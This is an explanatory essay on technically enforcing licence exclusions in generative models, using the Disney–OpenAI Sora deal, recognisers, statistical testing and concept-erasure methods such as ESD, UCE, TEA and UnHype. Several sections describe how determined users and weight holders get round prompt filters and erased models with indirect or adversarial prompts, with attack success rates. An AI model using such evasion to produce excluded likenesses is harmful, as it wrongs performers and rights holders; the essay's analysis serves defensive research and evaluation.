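# Can contractual limits on what a generative model produces be enforced technically?

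## What licences exclude and where a limit can be applied

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, video or sound on request. It learns from very large collections of existing work and can often reproduce things that belong to somebody, such as an actor's face, a singer's voice, a film studio's characters or the words of a song. Contracts for these models therefore often list things the model must not produce. Lawyers can name this content in a sentence, but keeping a model from producing it is an engineering problem, and its difficulty depends on who is trying to get the content out.

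A prominent example is the agreement that Walt Disney and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 11 December 2025. Disney agreed to license more than 200 cartoon figures, creatures and masked characters from its own films, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars for three years. Users of Sora, OpenAI's app for short AI-generated videos, would be able to put the characters in clips, and ChatGPT's image generator would be able to draw them. The licence also covered costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but it excluded performers' contributions, described as "any talent likenesses or voices". Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said on television that the characters' own voices were also excluded, according to TheWrap's *Bob Iger Insists $1 Billion OpenAI Deal Is Not a Threat*.

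The law firm Adams and Reese expects this split between a character and its performer to become standard in such licences, but the line is hard to draw. Disney's list included animated or illustrated versions of Han Solo, Luke Skywalker and Iron Man, whom most people know by an actor's face. A drawing that fans recognise as Han Solo will probably look somewhat like Harrison Ford. Cherlow and Shraga (2026), in *From Template to Cautionary Tale*, similarly ask whether a voice or performance style that drifts towards a well-known actor's resembles the character or the performer. Someone has to decide this before an engineer can build a filter that allows one and blocks the other.

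The agreement also restricted what users could do with the licensed characters. Axios' *Walt Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, license characters for Sora* (2025) reported a ban on long-form video, a "voluminous brand appendix" of unwanted uses, and a joint committee to watch for breaches. The appendix never became public. Cherlow and Shraga guess that Disney might have objected to scenes in which ageless characters grow old or die, or in which friendly ones fight. A program that recognises Mickey Mouse is little help in enforcing a rule like that, because the rule allows Mickey and restricts only what happens to him.

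On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora, which had been using a great deal of computing power, and the Disney deal ended with it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the app went offline on 26 April. The transaction had never been completed, according to unnamed people cited by CGTN (2026), and the characters had not yet reached users, so nobody tested the exclusion at scale. It would have been needed, because Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* notes that some months earlier users had been able to generate the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent, and that OpenAI had tightened its controls in response.

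On 9 November 2026, Disney announced its next big arrangement, a multi-year alliance with Adobe. Adobe (2026) describes proprietary models customised with Disney's characters, environments and visual styles, for use by Disney's own creative teams. Disney's theme-park designers are already experimenting with a model that turns rough sketches into finished concept art, and models for visual effects and post-production are to follow. Sora would have let anyone with an account use the characters, but the users of these models work for the company that owns them, and few have a reason to make a model produce embarrassing pictures.

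Even a private model needs limits. Adobe builds the models in its Firefly Foundry service on top of Firefly, its general family of models (Adobe, 2025). Disney's material therefore adds to what the model has already learned from other sources, and a studio employee could still ask for a face or character that Disney has no right to use.

### Who promises what to whom

Two contracts usually link the owner of a face or a character to the person typing a request. The first is between a rights holder, the person or company whose likeness, character or work the contract protects, and a developer, the company that trains the model. The developer also controls the original weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The rights holder permits some uses but not others, and the developer promises to keep the model within those limits. A trade body can negotiate for many rights holders at once,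 as the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, did in its agreement with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

In its published commitments to Disney, OpenAI promised "reasonable controls across the service", and both companies affirmed that they would maintain robust controls to respect content owners' rights and people's control over their own voice and likeness. A promise to maintain controls is weaker than a promise that a face will never appear, and choosing between them is one of a drafter's main decisions. According to Cherlow and Shraga, Disney also kept approval rights and the power to have videos taken down.

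The actors whose faces the agreement excluded were not parties to it. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, said it would monitor the deal and that Disney and OpenAI had both assured it they would meet their obligations to performers. An actor who found her face in a Sora video would presumably have had to rely on her own contracts with the studio or on the law protecting likenesses.

The second contract is between the developer and either a customer, meaning a business that runs the model or builds on it under licence, or the user who types the prompts. The developer promises access. The customer promises to follow the rules and, commonly, to impose them on its own users, while a user accepts terms of service that forbid certain requests. The same company can license material to a developer and be its customer. Disney was to license its characters to OpenAI and also become a large customer, building products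 on OpenAI's models.

The rights holder normally has a contract with the developer but none with the user. If a user gets the model to produce an excluded face, the rights holder's contractual complaint is against the developer, which is left with a claim against a stranger who accepted its terms of service. Cherlow and Shraga treat it as an open question whether a platform is liable when it took reasonable precautions and the user wilfully evaded them. A developer that signs a contract with the rights holder is in effect answering for users whom it can restrain only through its terms of service and its engineering.

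### How the models work

Most text-to-image models have two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and phrases with related meanings tend to get similar numbers. A second network makes the picture by removing noise. To train it, engineers take a captioned image, add random noise and ask the network to estimate what they added. Write ε for the noise, x for the noisy image, t for how far the noising has gone and c for the encoded caption. Training adjusts the network f so that the squared error

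‖ε − f(x, t, c)‖²

becomes small on average over a huge number of images. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, often over a few dozen steps, until an image remains. Many video models do the same to a whole stack of frames.

In many systems the program makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (∅), and exaggerates the difference:

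f(x, t, ∅) + s × [f(x, t, c) − f(x, t, ∅)]

When s is above 1, the image follows the prompt more closely. The bracketed term is the prompt's effect on the image, and some methods for removing a character train the model to cancel or reverse that effect.

The network responds to the encoder's numbers and doesn't look up names in a list, so a description can lead it to much the same picture as the name would. An indirect prompt, which describes the excluded content without naming it, can therefore succeed even when the model doesn't detect that a word is being avoided.

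A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

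A model's chance of reproducing a lyric word for word depends heavily on the probability it gives each correct token. Suppose a lyric is 200 tokens long and the program draws each token according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting the whole lyric word for word is less than one in a billion. At 0.99 it is about 13 per cent. Training on a song that appears on thousands of web pages can push a model towards the higher figure, and the opening line may then be enough to produce the rest. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some requests, but a model that declines to recite a lyric may still have it in its weights.

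Characters pose a harder problem than lyrics. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, calls this the "Snoopy problem" (Roytburg, 2025, *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood*). Powerful models are very hard to train without some memorisation, and copyright protects a character in the abstract. A model that has learned what Snoopy looks like can therefore infringe without copying any particular drawing of him.

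### Five places to apply a limit

A developer can apply a limit at the training data, the weights, the prompt, the output or the user's account.

Leaving material out of the training data is the most thorough option. Adobe says that it trains Firefly only on content it has permission or rights to use, and that it does not mine the web. But training a large model is slow and expensive, so an exclusion that the parties agree on after training comes too late for the model already in service. The exclusion is also likely to have gaps, because a famous face turns up in crowd shots, posters and fan art that nobody labelled with a name.

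Cherlow and Shraga say that the Disney agreement barred OpenAI from training on Disney's material, though Disney's announcement does not mention training. But a model that had never seen Stitch could hardly draw him on request. Either Sora had already learned the characters from earlier data, which a ban on training would not change, or the service would have given it reference pictures when a user asked for a character. Sag reads the deal as permission for outputs that would otherwise infringe, which is compatible with both explanations. The full terms stayed private, so the question remains open.

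After training, the developer can change the model's weights. Concept erasure alters an image or video model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, character, style or kind of content. Unlearning alters a language model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. Every copy of the altered weights includes the change, which makes both methods attractive when the model will leave the developer's servers.

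A prompt filter checks the request before the model runs. It may be a list of banned names or a second model that classifies requests by what the user seems to want. These filters usually need little computation, and blocking a request avoids the computation of generating an image. However, they cannot check the image itself, because it does not exist yet. An innocent request can produce Darth Vader, which is why Sag says that developers without a licence must aggressively filter outputs as well as prompts.

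At the output stage, a classifier can check each finished image or text before release and block those it flags, however the user worded the request. It needs a workable definition of the excluded content, and it can block too much or too little. Under the Disney agreement, a classifier that blocked every drawn Han Solo would have withheld something OpenAI had the right to offer, while a looser one might have let an actor's face through. People can also review outputs after release and take them down, which the joint committee was meant to help do. Cherlow and Shraga doubt that takedowns do much once a clip has spread to other platforms, and their doubt seems justified.

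Account controls restrict the user rather than the content. The developer can verify age or identity, cap the number of requests, keep logs and suspend people who break the rules. These measures rarely stop a first attempt, but they make repeated attempts harder and link a breach to someone who accepted the terms. Disney's in-house models have an advantage here over any public app because the company knows and employs their users.

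### Whom the limit must withstand

An exclusion that stops one person may not stop another, so a claim that a safeguard "works" means little without a description of who is trying to get around it.

Ordinary users who aren't trying to get round the limits may still receive excluded content, because they used a name without thinking about it or because the model generated a face like a famous person's without being asked to. The main concern with these users is scale. If one request in 100,000 goes wrong, a service that handles ten million requests a day produces about a hundred failures daily.

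The determined user has the same interface as the ordinary user. He has prompt-only access, which means that he can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect or change the model. He keeps rewording requests and trying indirect prompts, and may use adversarial prompts, which he or a program has chosen or optimised to get past a safeguard. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, he has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success after a thousand attempts, and one video may be all he needs. Suspensions and caps on requests therefore matter far more against him than against the ordinary user.

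Someone with access to a model's weights has a copy of the model and can inspect it, retrain it or strip safeguards from it. They may be a customer running the model on their own machines, a hobbyist who downloaded published weights, or a thief. Prompt filters, output classifiers and account rules are separate software around the model, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Only limits in the training data or the weights stay with the copy, and the holder can try to undo those by training the model further on the missing material.

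Where the weights are held determines which of these people a contractual limit has to withstand. OpenAI ran Sora as its own service, so unless the weights were stolen, the Disney exclusion had to withstand only people who could do no more than prompt the model. For customised services, announcements tend to omit the details needed to tell who has access to the weights. Adobe promises Firefly Foundry's customers full ownership of their training data and of the models' outputs, but a business can own both without holding the weights.

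## Turning an exclusion clause into a test

To test whether a model's outputs break a ban on talent likenesses and voices, someone must first define which pictures and sounds the ban covers. Lawyers can leave that open and argue about a particular video later, but a tester has to apply one standard to thousands of outputs. The tester also needs to know how many failures are too many and whose prompts count.

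### What counts as a likeness

A licensed character whom audiences know through one actor is the hardest case. Videomaker's *Landmark agreement means Disney characters are coming to OpenAI Sora* took the Disney exclusion to mean that a user who asked for Wolverine would get a generic comic-book figure, without the film actor's looks or voice. A flat drawing is easy to judge by that standard, but The Walt Disney Company also licensed animated versions, and computer animation can look almost like film. Princess Leia could have lifelike skin and Carrie Fisher's features and still count as animated.

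American courts faced a similar dispute over robots. In the 1990s Host International, with a licence from Paramount, opened airport bars that copied the set of the sitcom *Cheers* and put two animatronic figures in them. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played the regulars Norm and Cliff, sued. According to Busch, in *Wendt v. Host International, Inc*, the trial court compared photographs of the actors and the robots, found no resemblance and dismissed the case. The trial judge called the facial features "totally different", as quoted in a later dissent on Justia. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the dismissal in 1997 because a reasonable jury might find the robots sufficiently like the men. Judge Alex Kozinski argued in a dissent quoted by FindLaw that it was "impossible to recreate the character without evoking the image of the actor".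 If he was right, a contract that licenses the character but excludes the actor's likeness partly contradicts itself.

A generated face can also resemble somebody by accident. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) paired the names of 1,269 public figures with invented near-misses, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When an image model hasn't learned a name, it tends to generate a plausible invented face, and some of these faces will look like a real person. The rights holder may not care whether the model learned the face or produced it by chance, but the difference matters to the developer because removing an actor from the model cannot prevent a chance resemblance.

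A test for likeness has to examine the picture, because the prompt doesn't settle the question either. An indirect prompt can produce an actor's face, and naming the actor doesn't always produce it. When Alper and colleagues prompted models in the Flux family with the name of the actor Casey Wilson, they got generic faces that did not match hers.

Everyone may recognise the person in a caricature and still disagree about whether the picture is allowed. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* describes a suit by the drag performer Vicky Vox over an allegedly similar character in the Netflix cartoon *Q-Force*. In March 2026 a California appeals court sided with Netflix on free-speech grounds. Paris Hilton had more success in her suit against Hallmark over a birthday card that used her image. Davis Wright Tremaine (2010) reports that the trial court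 rejected Hallmark's free-speech defence and that the Ninth Circuit at first affirmed, after a long discussion of whether the card had transformed her image into something new. A face-matching program cannot determine whether an image has been transformed in that sense. A contract can also be stricter than the law, and a ban on "any" likeness arguably covers a caricature that a court would protect.

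Voices raise the same difficulty. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists the singer Tom Waits among the people whose lawsuits shaped this area of law. He won against the snack maker Frito-Lay over an advertisement in which another man imitated his singing. A program might have correctly told the two voices apart, and Waits would still have had a case. Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025) illustrated the Disney exclusion with Woody from *Toy Story*, who doesn't have an actor's face but speaks with Tom Hanks's voice. Hanks's brother Jim, who sounds much like him, voices Woody in many games and toys. A tester would need to know whether an output that matched Jim's voice broke the ban and, if so, which brother's voice it counted as.

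### Choosing a recogniser

A recogniser is a program or person that decides whether an output contains the excluded content. A face-recognition model is the obvious choice for faces. It turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The tester supplies a reference photograph and chooses the score that counts as a likeness. In tests by Alper and colleagues, pictures of Casey Wilson from one family of models scored above 0.37 against her photograph, while the generic Flux faces scored below 0.07. Those cases are easy to separate, but a dispute would probably concern a picture that scored in between.

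These scores agree only moderately with people's judgements of resemblance. Alper and colleagues took generated pictures of 100 celebrities and had nine people rate each one's resemblance to a real photograph. The correlation between the ratings and the model's scores was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It was 0.74 for white celebrities and 0.36 for Asian ones, and 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. The groups were small, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a threshold that suits a white male actor could be wrong for an Asian actress. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) suggests one possible reason, which is that telling people apart is a different skill from judging how alike they look. In that study, a network trained to identify people predicted human judgements of similarity less well than one trained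 to reconstruct the same photographs, and both fell well short of the best score possible given how much the human judges disagreed.

A face-recognition model also works only on images that show a face. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, a paper on removing content by retraining a model's text encoder, point out that the usual celebrity detector counts an image without a detectable face as "not recognised". With one older removal method, the detector found a face in only 66 to 74 per cent of the images that were supposed to show the removed celebrities, so part of that method's good score came from images with no detectable face. The same rule would pass a picture of an actor from behind in a famous costume. The *Cheers* trial judge did roughly what the detector does, comparing photographs of faces, and the appeals court did not accept that comparison as decisive.

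A vision-language model answers questions in words about a whole image, so it can consider the costume and setting. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 openly downloadable models on 14,809 images that people had labelled. The most accurate model was right 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for answering "no" to every image. The better models caught most of the protected content but raised many false alarms. The task was harder than a contract test, because the models had to spot any celebrity, character or logo without knowing which one to look for.

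A narrower question gets better results. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether an image showed a particular person or character. On 100 pictures from the unaltered image model, it recognised the target more than 99 per cent of the time. But those pictures came from prompts that named the target, so the result is little evidence of how well Gemini judges borderline resemblance. Grebe and colleagues also told Gemini to answer "no" if it was unsure. That is reasonable in research, but the same instruction in a contractual test would settle every doubtful picture in the developer's favour.

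A tester must check the recogniser on each protected person, because a model that performs well in general may still fail to recognise a particular face. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that the vision-language model InternVL3.5-14B reliably recognised only Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the celebrities in the trial. It identified none of four photographs of the footballer Lionel Messi and mistook one for the actor Chris Hemsworth. If a test for Messi's likeness used that recogniser, an image model that drew him on every request would pass.

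A human panel comes closest to a jury, but it also needs a cut-off. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses a graded scale that was written for an AI judge but would also suit people. "Fair" means an ambiguous resemblance in features such as hair or the outline of the face. "Good" means that somebody in the picture appears to represent the person, even if the face is distorted. Counting "fair" as a breach can only raise the measured failure rate. The choice of panel also matters because fans of a film will recognise an actor from a coat and a hat, while people who have never seen it will need the face. Even a unanimous panel can decide only whether the picture looks like the actor, and Hoag and colleagues say of their own results that the legal test is different.

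The choice of recogniser can change the result more than the choice of safeguard does. Farashah and colleagues ran two recognisers for nudity over the same images from an unaltered model. A detector of exposed body parts flagged 67.9 per cent of them, and a vision-language model trained to judge safety flagged 11.5 per cent. After nudity was removed from the model, the figures were 12.2 and 0.3 per cent. The detector had been flagging the shoulders and midriffs of clothed people. Nudity is arguably easier to define than likeness, so the parties to a likeness clause should expect at least as much room for disagreement unless they agree in advance on the recogniser, its version, the reference photographs and the cut-off.

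### An average or a single failure

With a recogniser in place, the parties can write the test down. Farashah and colleagues give a definition that works for any excluded content. Let φ(y) be 1 if the recogniser finds the content in output y, and 0 if it does not. Let M(p) be what the model produces from prompt p, which varies from run to run because generation starts from random noise. Let P be a distribution of prompts, meaning a set of possible requests with a probability for each. The risk is then the average

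R(M, P) = E[φ(M(p))], with p drawn from P.

A tester can estimate the long-run share of outputs that would contain the excluded content if prompts came from a distribution P. The tester draws n prompts from P, generates an image from each, and divides the number of images marked as containing the content by n.

The result depends on P as much as on the model. Hoag and colleagues' benchmark has 1,809 prompts. A third name the protected person, character or logo, and two thirds only describe it. The same model would get a different score with a different mix. A tester can also make a failure look rare by adding unrelated prompts. Suppose a model produces an excluded actor half the time when asked for him. If the test contains 99 requests for landscapes for every request for the actor, the measured risk is 0.5 per cent. Farashah and colleagues avoid this by measuring removal on prompts that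 made the original model produce the content.

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter standard. If a developer has removed Mickey Mouse, the model should never produce him, whatever the user does. The paper's testing system, STACE, invents a strategy, makes ten images with it and records a failure if the recogniser returns 1 for any of them. A model meets this standard only if φ(M(p)) = 0 for every prompt and every run. Xue and colleagues also report the share of images the recogniser flags, so the same experiment yields an average.

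A contract in which the developer promises that its model "will not generate" an actor's face adopts the worst-case standard, even if the drafters did not intend it, because the promise allows no exceptions, however many images the model generates. The rights holder needs only one picture to show a breach, and can search millions of outputs for it or ask a specialist to produce it. To prove compliance, the developer would have to show that the model cannot produce such a picture, which no finite number of tests can do. The damages for a single obscure image may be trivial, but it is still a breach. A promise to keep the risk below a stated rate, on stated prompts and as measured by a named recogniser, is weaker, but both parties can check it.

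### Retries, sample sizes and volume

If each of a user's attempts succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With a risk of 2 per cent and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average risk of 2 per cent could mean that every prompt works one time in 50, or that one prompt in 50 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt achieves nothing, but a user who finds one that works can reuse it as often as he likes and share it. The formula also leaves out what he can learn from near-misses. For a determined user, the 64 per cent may well be too low.

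Small tests cannot support small failure rates. Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and sees no failures. If the true risk is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any r that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The largest r that survives satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer that wants to claim a risk below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a single failure. If one failure turns up, it needs about 47,000 in all.

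Published experiments are usually far smaller. Grebe and colleagues removed a person or character from an image model, then tested each removal with 100 images. They found no images of Angela Merkel or Disney's Stitch, and one each of Albert Einstein and the cartoon hero Son Goku. These results are good for comparing methods but provide limited evidence for a contract. No failures in 100 images rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, and one failure rules out only those above about 5 per cent. The images also came from just ten prompt templates, with ten images each. If images from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less information than images from 100 separate prompts would. If they always do, the 100 images count as only ten, and the upper bound for a result with no failures rises from about 3 per cent to about 26 per cent.

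The recogniser's own errors add to the work. If it misses one likeness in five, a tester needs 37,500 clean results instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. False alarms add even more work. A recogniser that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent pictures will flag about 300 in a test of 30,000, while a true risk of 1 in 10,000 would produce about three real breaches. People would have to sort through the flags to find the breaches. Showing all 30,000 pictures to a panel of nine, as Alper and colleagues did with their hundred, would take 270,000 judgements. It makes more sense to have a program screen everything and people review what it flags, along with a random sample of what it passes.

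At a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten million requests like those tested would still produce about 1,000 breaches. For an even chance of no breaches, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14 million. Demonstrating that would take some 43 million tests without a breach, so a large service cannot realistically prove by testing that its model "will not generate" the excluded content.

### Prompts that the test leaves out

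All these bounds apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the prompts. A model might fail on a single strange phrase and on nothing else. If ordinary users type that phrase once in a billion requests, 30,000 tests on ordinary prompts will almost certainly produce no failures, and the claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 will be true. Anyone who knows the phrase can still make the model fail every time. A test on ordinary prompts that finds no failures, however large, therefore places no limit on how often adversarial prompts succeed.

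In practice, ordinary and adversarial tests give very different results. In tests by Farashah and colleagues, one removal method left erased celebrities recognisable in 5.2 per cent of images from ordinary prompts. When attackers had access to the model's weights, 38 per cent of attacks succeeded, though on only 50 images. Adversarial tests also differ from one another. Xue and colleagues found an erased Mickey Mouse in none of 100 images from prompts that GPT-5 had written to bring him back, but in 20 of 100 from STACE, which had a copy of the model and adapted its strategy after each round.

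A few determined users can also cause at least as many breaches as everyone else combined. Suppose one ordinary request in 10,000 causes a breach, one request in 1,000 comes from somebody trying to get round the safeguard, and a tenth of those attempts succeed. Over ten million requests, ordinary users would cause about 1,000 breaches, and the determined users would cause another 1,000 with only 10,000 requests.

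A developer can add adversarial prompts to the test and report the attack success rate, but this rate gives only a lower limit on the worst-case risk. A sample of ordinary prompts can give an upper limit because future requests will resemble past ones, whereas attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. If testers succeed 20 per cent of the time, the worst case is at least that bad. If they never succeed, the result shows only that those testers, with that access and amount of effort, did not find a successful attack.

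## Removing a person or character from an image or video model

A developer can try to lower these failure rates with concept erasure, which changes the model itself. Every method needs a substitute for the excluded content and a way to leave the rest of the model alone. The methods differ mainly in which part of the model they change. Researchers have tested most of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image model whose weights anyone can download. Results on a model that old are weak evidence about current products.

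### Training the model away from a name

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, uses the original model to work out what the altered one should do. The developer freezes one copy of the model and trains another. Write f for the frozen copy's noise estimate, g for the estimate of the copy in training, c for the encoded name and ∅ for an empty prompt. As Grebe and colleagues set it out, the training target is

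f(x, t, ∅) − γ × [f(x, t, c) − f(x, t, ∅)]

and training makes the squared error ‖g(x, t, c) − target‖² as small as possible.

The term f(x, t, ∅) is the model's estimate without a prompt. The bracket is the change in that estimate when the actor's name is added, which moves a generic picture toward one of the actor. Normal generation adds a multiple of this change to follow the prompt, while ESD subtracts one. γ sets how much ESD subtracts. At zero the name would have no effect, and higher values push the picture away from the actor.

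The push grows again in use. Suppose training hits its target exactly and leaves the empty prompt alone. Putting the new estimate into the usual guidance formula gives

f(x, t, ∅) − sγ × [f(x, t, c) − f(x, t, ∅)]

so a user who raises s to make the model follow the prompt more closely gets a picture even further from the actor.

Each training step works on a half-finished image, which the program makes by running the generator part of the way. The whole process takes about 40 minutes on one graphics card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to Farashah and colleagues.

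ESD doesn't specify who should appear instead. Other methods name an anchor, such as "a man" for a male actor, and train the altered model to treat the actor's name as if it were the anchor. *A Concept is More Than a Word* gives the general form, with a for the anchor and p for content that should stay:

‖g(x, t, c) − f(x, t, a)‖² + ‖g(x, t, p) − f(x, t, p)‖²

The second term penalises any change to the preserved content. ESD's target has no such term, which is one reason to expect ESD to do more damage to other content.

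GEM, the method of Grebe and colleagues, combines the anchor with ESD's push. If d₁ is the distance from the altered model's estimate to the original's estimate for the anchor, and d₂ the distance to the original's estimate for the name, GEM minimises

max(0, d₁ − η × d₂)

where η sets the strength of the push. To remove a person or character, it trains only on the first five steps of generation. Removing one from FLUX, a much newer image model, took less than a minute and a half.

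A bare name is also a narrow target for removal. *A Concept is More Than a Word* replaces it with a set of everyday prompts, such as the actor Henry Cavill smiling or waving. In a test that removed ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an AI judge rated how much the results still resembled them. With ESD, switching from names to prompt sets lowered the average resemblance from 11.8 to 5.5 per cent of the maximum, and raised it from 31.7 to 46.2 per cent for celebrities who should have stayed. Long prompts with scenery and other people gave worse erasure than moderately detailed ones, probably because the actor accounted for less of the picture.

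### Editing the layers that read the prompt

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers, which match each region of the image to the relevant words. These layers multiply the encoded words by matrices of learned numbers. Gandikota and several of the same colleagues published Unified Concept Editing (UCE) in 2024. UCE changes only those matrices, and it calculates the change directly, without training.

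Take one such matrix, W, and call its replacement W′. Let e be the encoding of a name to erase, a the encoding of its anchor and p the encoding of something to preserve. UCE chooses W′ to minimise

Σ ‖W′e − Wa‖² + Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

where the first sum runs over everything on the erasure list and the second over everything on the preservation list. The first asks the new matrix to treat "Harrison Ford" as the old one treated "a man". The second asks it to treat everybody else as before. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and setting its derivative to zero gives the solution:

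W′ = (Σ W a eᵀ + Σ W p pᵀ) (Σ e eᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so e eᵀ is a square matrix. The inverse exists only if the two lists together cover every direction in the space of encodings. When they don't, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes the inverse possible and also discourages unnecessary change.

The calculation takes about two seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 12 on FLUX. That speed would suit a developer whose exclusion list changes every month. But the formula uses only encoded words and doesn't check what the model draws, so a description that isn't on the list may still produce the actor's likeness.

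### Training against what remains

An erased model may still produce the actor from other prompts. Adversarially trained methods look for such prompts during training and erase those too. In outline, the developer minimises over the weights the worst erasure error that a search over inputs can find:

min over weights of [max over inputs of the erasure error]

AdvUnlearn (2024) alternates between searching for inputs that bring the erased content back and correcting the model against them. It changes only the text encoder and adds a loss term to preserve the model's output on ordinary prompts. STEREO (2025) finishes the search first, then returns to the original model and erases the content once, using all the inputs it found. The final model therefore avoids the damage caused by repeated edits during the search.

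The search can be slow. Estimates of AdvUnlearn's running time range from about two and a half hours in *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) to 15 hours in tests by Farashah and colleagues. In *UnHype*, STEREO took only about 42 minutes, hardly longer than ESD. On ordinary prompts the search gains little, so the case for adversarial training depends on how the model performs under attack. *UnHype* lists results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the unaltered model produced it for 74.7 per cent of the 95 test prompts. ESD reduced that to 3.2 per cent, and AdvUnlearn and STEREO both reduced it to 1.1 per cent, a difference of two images.

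### Retraining only the text encoder

TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, retrains the text encoder that feeds the image generator and leaves the generator itself unchanged. The training data are pairs of prompts, one naming the celebrity and the other describing a similar scene without them. A small network called a discriminator learns to tell the encodings of the two kinds apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second loss term keeps the encodings of the prompts without the celebrity close to what they were. If training succeeds, the generator receives much the same encoding whether or not the user named the celebrity. In the nudity tests, training took about five seconds.

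The method comes with a bound on the average risk that remains after erasure:

risk on erased prompts ≤ risk on safe prompts + D

Here D measures how well anyone could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart from their encodings. It is the largest gap, across a chosen family of classifiers, between the share of erased prompts a classifier flags and the share of safe prompts it flags.

To prove this, let h(z) be the chance that a picture generated from the encoding z shows the actor. This chance depends only on z because the generator is frozen. For any cut-off u between 0 and 1, the rule "flag z if h(z) is above u" is a classifier, so the shares of the two groups that it flags differ by at most D. The average of h over a group is the integral of its flagged share from u = 0 to u = 1, so the two averages also differ by at most D.

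The bound is correct, but a developer can't just measure D and put the number in a contract, because the family of classifiers has to include the rules based on h, which depend on everything the image generator does. TEA's discriminator has two layers, and Farashah and colleagues' later check used a linear classifier. A more capable classifier might separate the prompts even if these fail. A guarantee of 1 per cent is also hard to meet. Even if the safe prompts carry no risk, it requires the best possible classifier, given equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, to be wrong at least 49.5 per cent of the time.

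Farashah and colleagues also prove that the contest between encoder and discriminator has an equilibrium at which D is zero. The proof assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity and an encoder that can merge the two groups while barely changing the safe one. It doesn't show that a few seconds of training reaches that equilibrium. The bound is also on an average risk, so a low bound for prompts that name the actor doesn't cover prompts that only describe him.

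### Results for celebrities and characters

Farashah and colleagues used TEA to remove one, five and ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in separate tests. Each test used 250 prompts for the removed people and 2,500 for 100 celebrities the model was meant to keep. All the prompts came from five sentence templates, repeated with different random noise. A celebrity detector recognised the removed people in less than 1 per cent of images in every test. The one-person test removed only Melania Trump, so all 250 images tested the same face. The ten-person test had only 25 images for each removed person.

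Such a score means little without the share of images that contain a face, because the detector passes any picture without one. TEA's images contained a face at least 96.8 per cent of the time. When AdvUnlearn removed Melania Trump, only 70.8 per cent of its images contained a face, so about 73 of the 250 provided no evidence about whether the model could still draw hers. A perfect score on the remaining 177 would rule out only failure rates above about 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent if all 250 had contained a face. Pictures without a face are also less useful to people who ask for a portrait, since they presumably want a person in it.

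Longer lists need a different design. Wójcik and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, including Harrison Ford, Tom Hanks and Bryan Cranston, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. Their method, UnHype, uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the encoded prompt and outputs a small correction to the image model. If the prompt names someone on the list, the correction steers the picture towards "a man" or "a woman". Training pushes the correction towards zero for other prompts.

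The researchers made 25 images for each of the 100 removed celebrities and for each of 100 others. With UnHype, the detector still recognised the celebrity in 0.46 per cent of the images for the removed group, or about a dozen in 2,500, and in 86.4 per cent of those for the others. With UCE, it recognised 20.4 per cent for the removed group and only 33.3 per cent for the others. With MACE, an earlier method designed for long lists, the figures were 3.5 and 81.8 per cent. The results for UnHype don't include the share of images with a face, so some of its advantage could come from images without one.

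Every test prompt also used the celebrity's name. None asked for a character, such as Han Solo, which would be the obvious next test for a film studio. Wójcik and colleagues report that UnHype generalises to synonyms when it removes objects, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the synonyms in the aeroplane test ("aircraft", "plane" and "jet") also appear in the list of training words.

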